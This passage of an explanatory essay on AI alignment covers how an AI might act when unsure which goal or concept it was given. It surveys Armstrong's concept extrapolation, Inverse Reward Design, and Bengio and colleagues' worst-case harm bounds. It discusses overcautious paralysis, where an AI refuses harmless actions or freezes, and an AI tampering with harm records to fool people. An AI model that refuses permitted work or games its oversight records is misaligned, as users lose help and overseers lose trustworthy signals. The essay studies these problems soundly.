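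Judging each option by its worst score across the candidate meanings leads to paralysis when every option does badly under at least one of them. A commenter on the post pointed out that there may always be some remote possibility of a bad outcome, and suggested making the AI averse to losses instead of forbidding them. Byrnes wants "do nothing" to be acceptable whenever every other option is unacceptable. Another reader asked about cases where doing nothing is clearly worse. Byrnes agreed that freezing forever would eventually be a bad strategy for an AI, but was mainly thinking of systems that people don't yet trust.

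In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview by Daniel Filan, Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of the scores. A logarithm gives diminishing returns, so doubling a score adds the same amount whether the score starts at 10 or at 10,000, and one very large score no longer decides everything. If a fire engine scored a million instead of 1,000, the AI would still order 67 plums and 33 fire engines. But the plain sum gives each meaning equal weight, so the low probability of "red object" has no effect. Multiplying each logarithm by the probability of its meaning changes the order to 80 plums and 20 fire engines.

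Armstrong favors mixing candidates because people can disagree about how to trade off two values and still reject the extremes. Nobody knows how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but most people's answers don't lead to a world without art or a world without living people. Mixing could also help an AI that has learned from videos of happy people and doesn't know whether its goal is happy people or more videos. If the two compete for the same resources and the AI maximizes the sum of their logarithms, it gives half the resources to each, however few a video takes to make. That wastes half the resources, but an AI that made only whatever took the fewest resources might produce no happy people.

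Filan found a case where the mixture fails. One candidate goal is to keep Filan's bank balance high. Another is to keep it high until the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that keeps growing, reaches a certain length, and then to keep it low. Both goals fit all the evidence before that point, but afterwards they require opposite balances. Taking the minimum can then paralyse the AI, because any change to the balance is bad under one of the goals. Armstrong agreed that the mixture doesn't really work for directly opposed values and called it "more a placeholder than a full method". He would have the AI ignore a sudden reversal unless the person's behaviour gave some sign of it. That is sensible, but it requires the AI to narrow its list of candidates before combining them.

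### Planning around unknown terrain

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies worst-case planning to goals that an engineer writes by hand. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward function on maps with dirt and grass but forgets that the robot might also encounter lava.

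The robot treats the reward function as evidence about what the engineer wants, and takes into account the maps she had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces on the training maps)

Here β measures how good the engineer is at designing rewards. None of the training maps contains lava, so a reward function that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour as one that ignores it. The robot therefore learns nothing about the value of lava from the written reward, and should remain as uncertain about it as before.

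Averaging the possible rewards would discard the robot's uncertainty about them. If lava is equally likely to be worth −10 or +10, its average value is zero and the robot drives through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample a set of possible rewards and choose the route with the best worst-case result. Lava then counts as −10, and the robot goes round it.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on grid maps where 5% of the squares were lava. The cautious robot was much better at avoiding lava than one that took the written reward literally. It also did better when lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to another. The sensors had always agreed during training, so the robot couldn't tell which one the engineer had meant it to follow. It therefore headed for a target that both recognised.

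In more realistic versions, the robot had no lava detector and received 50 numbers describing each square. It still avoided lava when the reward depended directly on those numbers. The task was much harder when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as target before the robot began to plan.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the cautious robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one. From its training alone, it can't tell whether an unfamiliar square is gold or lava, so a worst-case rule has to reject both. They expect that asking the engineer follow-up questions will be essential.

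How often the robot gets stuck depends on what it compares its options with. If it compares every route with staying where it is, it stays put when its estimates of the reward vary too much. Comparing routes with typical behaviour on the training maps worked best in the experiments, perhaps because the test maps were so similar to them apart from the lava. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the general aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the possible goals. Low variation isn't enough, since an action can be equally bad under every goal.

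The robot can also look for the worst case over a whole route or separately for each square. Suppose a route crosses two unknown terrains, one worth −10 and the other +10, but the robot doesn't know which is which. The whole route is worth zero either way. If the robot assumes the worst for each square, however, it counts both terrains as −10 and values the route at −20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the square-by-square method much more reliable, probably because they could sample only a limited number of possible rewards.

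### Limiting harm under every plausible theory

Vetoes are less likely to paralyse an AI if only plausible candidate concepts have one. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare the problem to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. A majority vote can go wrong if that member is in the minority. If the committee uses the highest estimate of harm from any member, it can't underestimate the true risk.

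To decide which theories to consult, they rank them by probability and keep each theory that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the more likely ones. Suppose a burrito-maker finds an unfamiliar powder and has three theories about it:

| Theory | Probability | Chance that the burrito does harm | Has a veto if α is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spice | 70% | 0.1% | any value up to 1 |
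| Spice that upsets some people | 25% | 1% | about 0.26 or less |
| Poison | 5% | 90% | 0.05 or less |

Suppose the AI rejects anything with more than a 2% chance of harm. With α at 0.1, only the first two theories count, and it uses the powder. With α at 0.01, all three count, and it refuses. The average chance of harm is about 4.8%, so an AI that used the average would also refuse. A worst-case rule can therefore be less cautious than averaging if it leaves out the theory under which harm is most likely.

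Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest risk estimate among the theories kept is never below the true risk, if α is smaller than δ times the correct theory's prior probability. For 99% confidence in this bound when that prior is one in a thousand, α must be below 0.00001. An α that small keeps many unlikely theories, and a high risk estimate from any one of them can block an action.

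In Bengio and colleagues' experiment, an agent chose among ten actions, and an "explosion" ended the game if a reward was too high, so the most profitable actions were also the most dangerous. When α was close to 1, the safeguard rarely rejected anything and the agent often died. When α was close to zero, it rejected almost all actions, so the agent seldom died but earned little. Intermediate values worked about as well as averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful. They suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating safe actions.

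A small α offers a possible answer to Yudkowsky's object that fools people. The theory that a label marks actual harm and the theory that it marks recorded harm make the same predictions while the records are accurate, so evidence can't eliminate either. If α is small enough to keep both, and tampering with the records is harmful under the first theory, the AI can avoid tampering even the first time. But this requires the same low α that made the agent in the experiment reject almost everything.

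*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) extends the idea to instructions with several meanings. If a policy may be harmful under some interpretations, the safeguard can point to the safest option. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio says that an AI shouldn't take an action if it isn't sure whether the action would be harmful.

That rule assumes that doing nothing is safe. Suppose a user with diabetes has dangerously low blood sugar, and the only food available is an unfamiliar burrito. If the burrito has a 3% chance of causing harm and going without food has a 30% chance, a fixed limit of 1% would block the better option. The newer *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes measuring how much more likely harm is if the system answers than if it abstains, which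 would allow the burrito. But the proposal doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data, which is often the problem when examples fit several concepts.

### What happens when the world changes?

Armstrong thinks that a concept can stop working in a new situation, however carefully people drew its boundary. He calls this model splintering, and the task of carrying the concept over into the new situation concept extrapolation. Physicists had to do this with mass and energy when relativity replaced Newton's physics. People later extended the moral claim that "all men are created equal" to support votes for women, which its writers hadn't intended. In the simplest cases, such as whether a repainted car is still a car, there is only one sensible answer.

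On AXRP, Armstrong says he regards this as central to alignment because an AI's model of the world changes as the AI becomes more capable. If its goals keep their old definitions, he expects the result to "go hideously wrong". For example, a burrito-making AI's user might develop a wheat allergy. All five example burritos would then be dangerous, but they would still fit a narrow concept based on their ingredients.

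In *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so*, Armstrong proposes teaching an AI to preserve what usually happens around it. People usually eat the sushi they order, for instance, so the AI should avoid knocking it off a conveyor belt. He expects such an AI to be far too conservative at first. An AI surgeon might hurt its patients so that they felt as much pain after an operation as patients usually do. The next stage is therefore to reduce the conservatism without losing too much of the protection.

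*Reward splintering for AI design* suggests extending values in ways that fit people's preferences about their own values, such as consistency and respect for the individual. For example, if smiling and feeling happy no longer go together, the AI should favor the feeling. If several extensions still seem reasonable, it should take a conservative mix of them and accept that there may be nothing more to learn. ACE, which looks for competing concepts in images, was an early attempt at the first step, listing the possible extensions. Armstrong says no theory guarantees that extending human values will work or that it will fail.

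A defender of narrowness could reply that most tasks don't require the AI to extend any concept. The hope described on Arbital is that a sufficiently conservative AI would keep to options like those people had already approved, even after new abilities gave it many others. Votes for women are a harder case, because an AI that kept to the original examples of voters would have excluded half the population. But people reached that change through many decades of argument, and a defender could say that people should decide on the next such change too. The AI would only have to notice that the old concept no longer fits, then stop and ask.

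As with the mirror-image burrito, the AI can notice this only if it can tell which differences matter. Stopping isn't always safe either, because an AI that manages a hospital's drug supplies can't wait for people to agree on a new concept.
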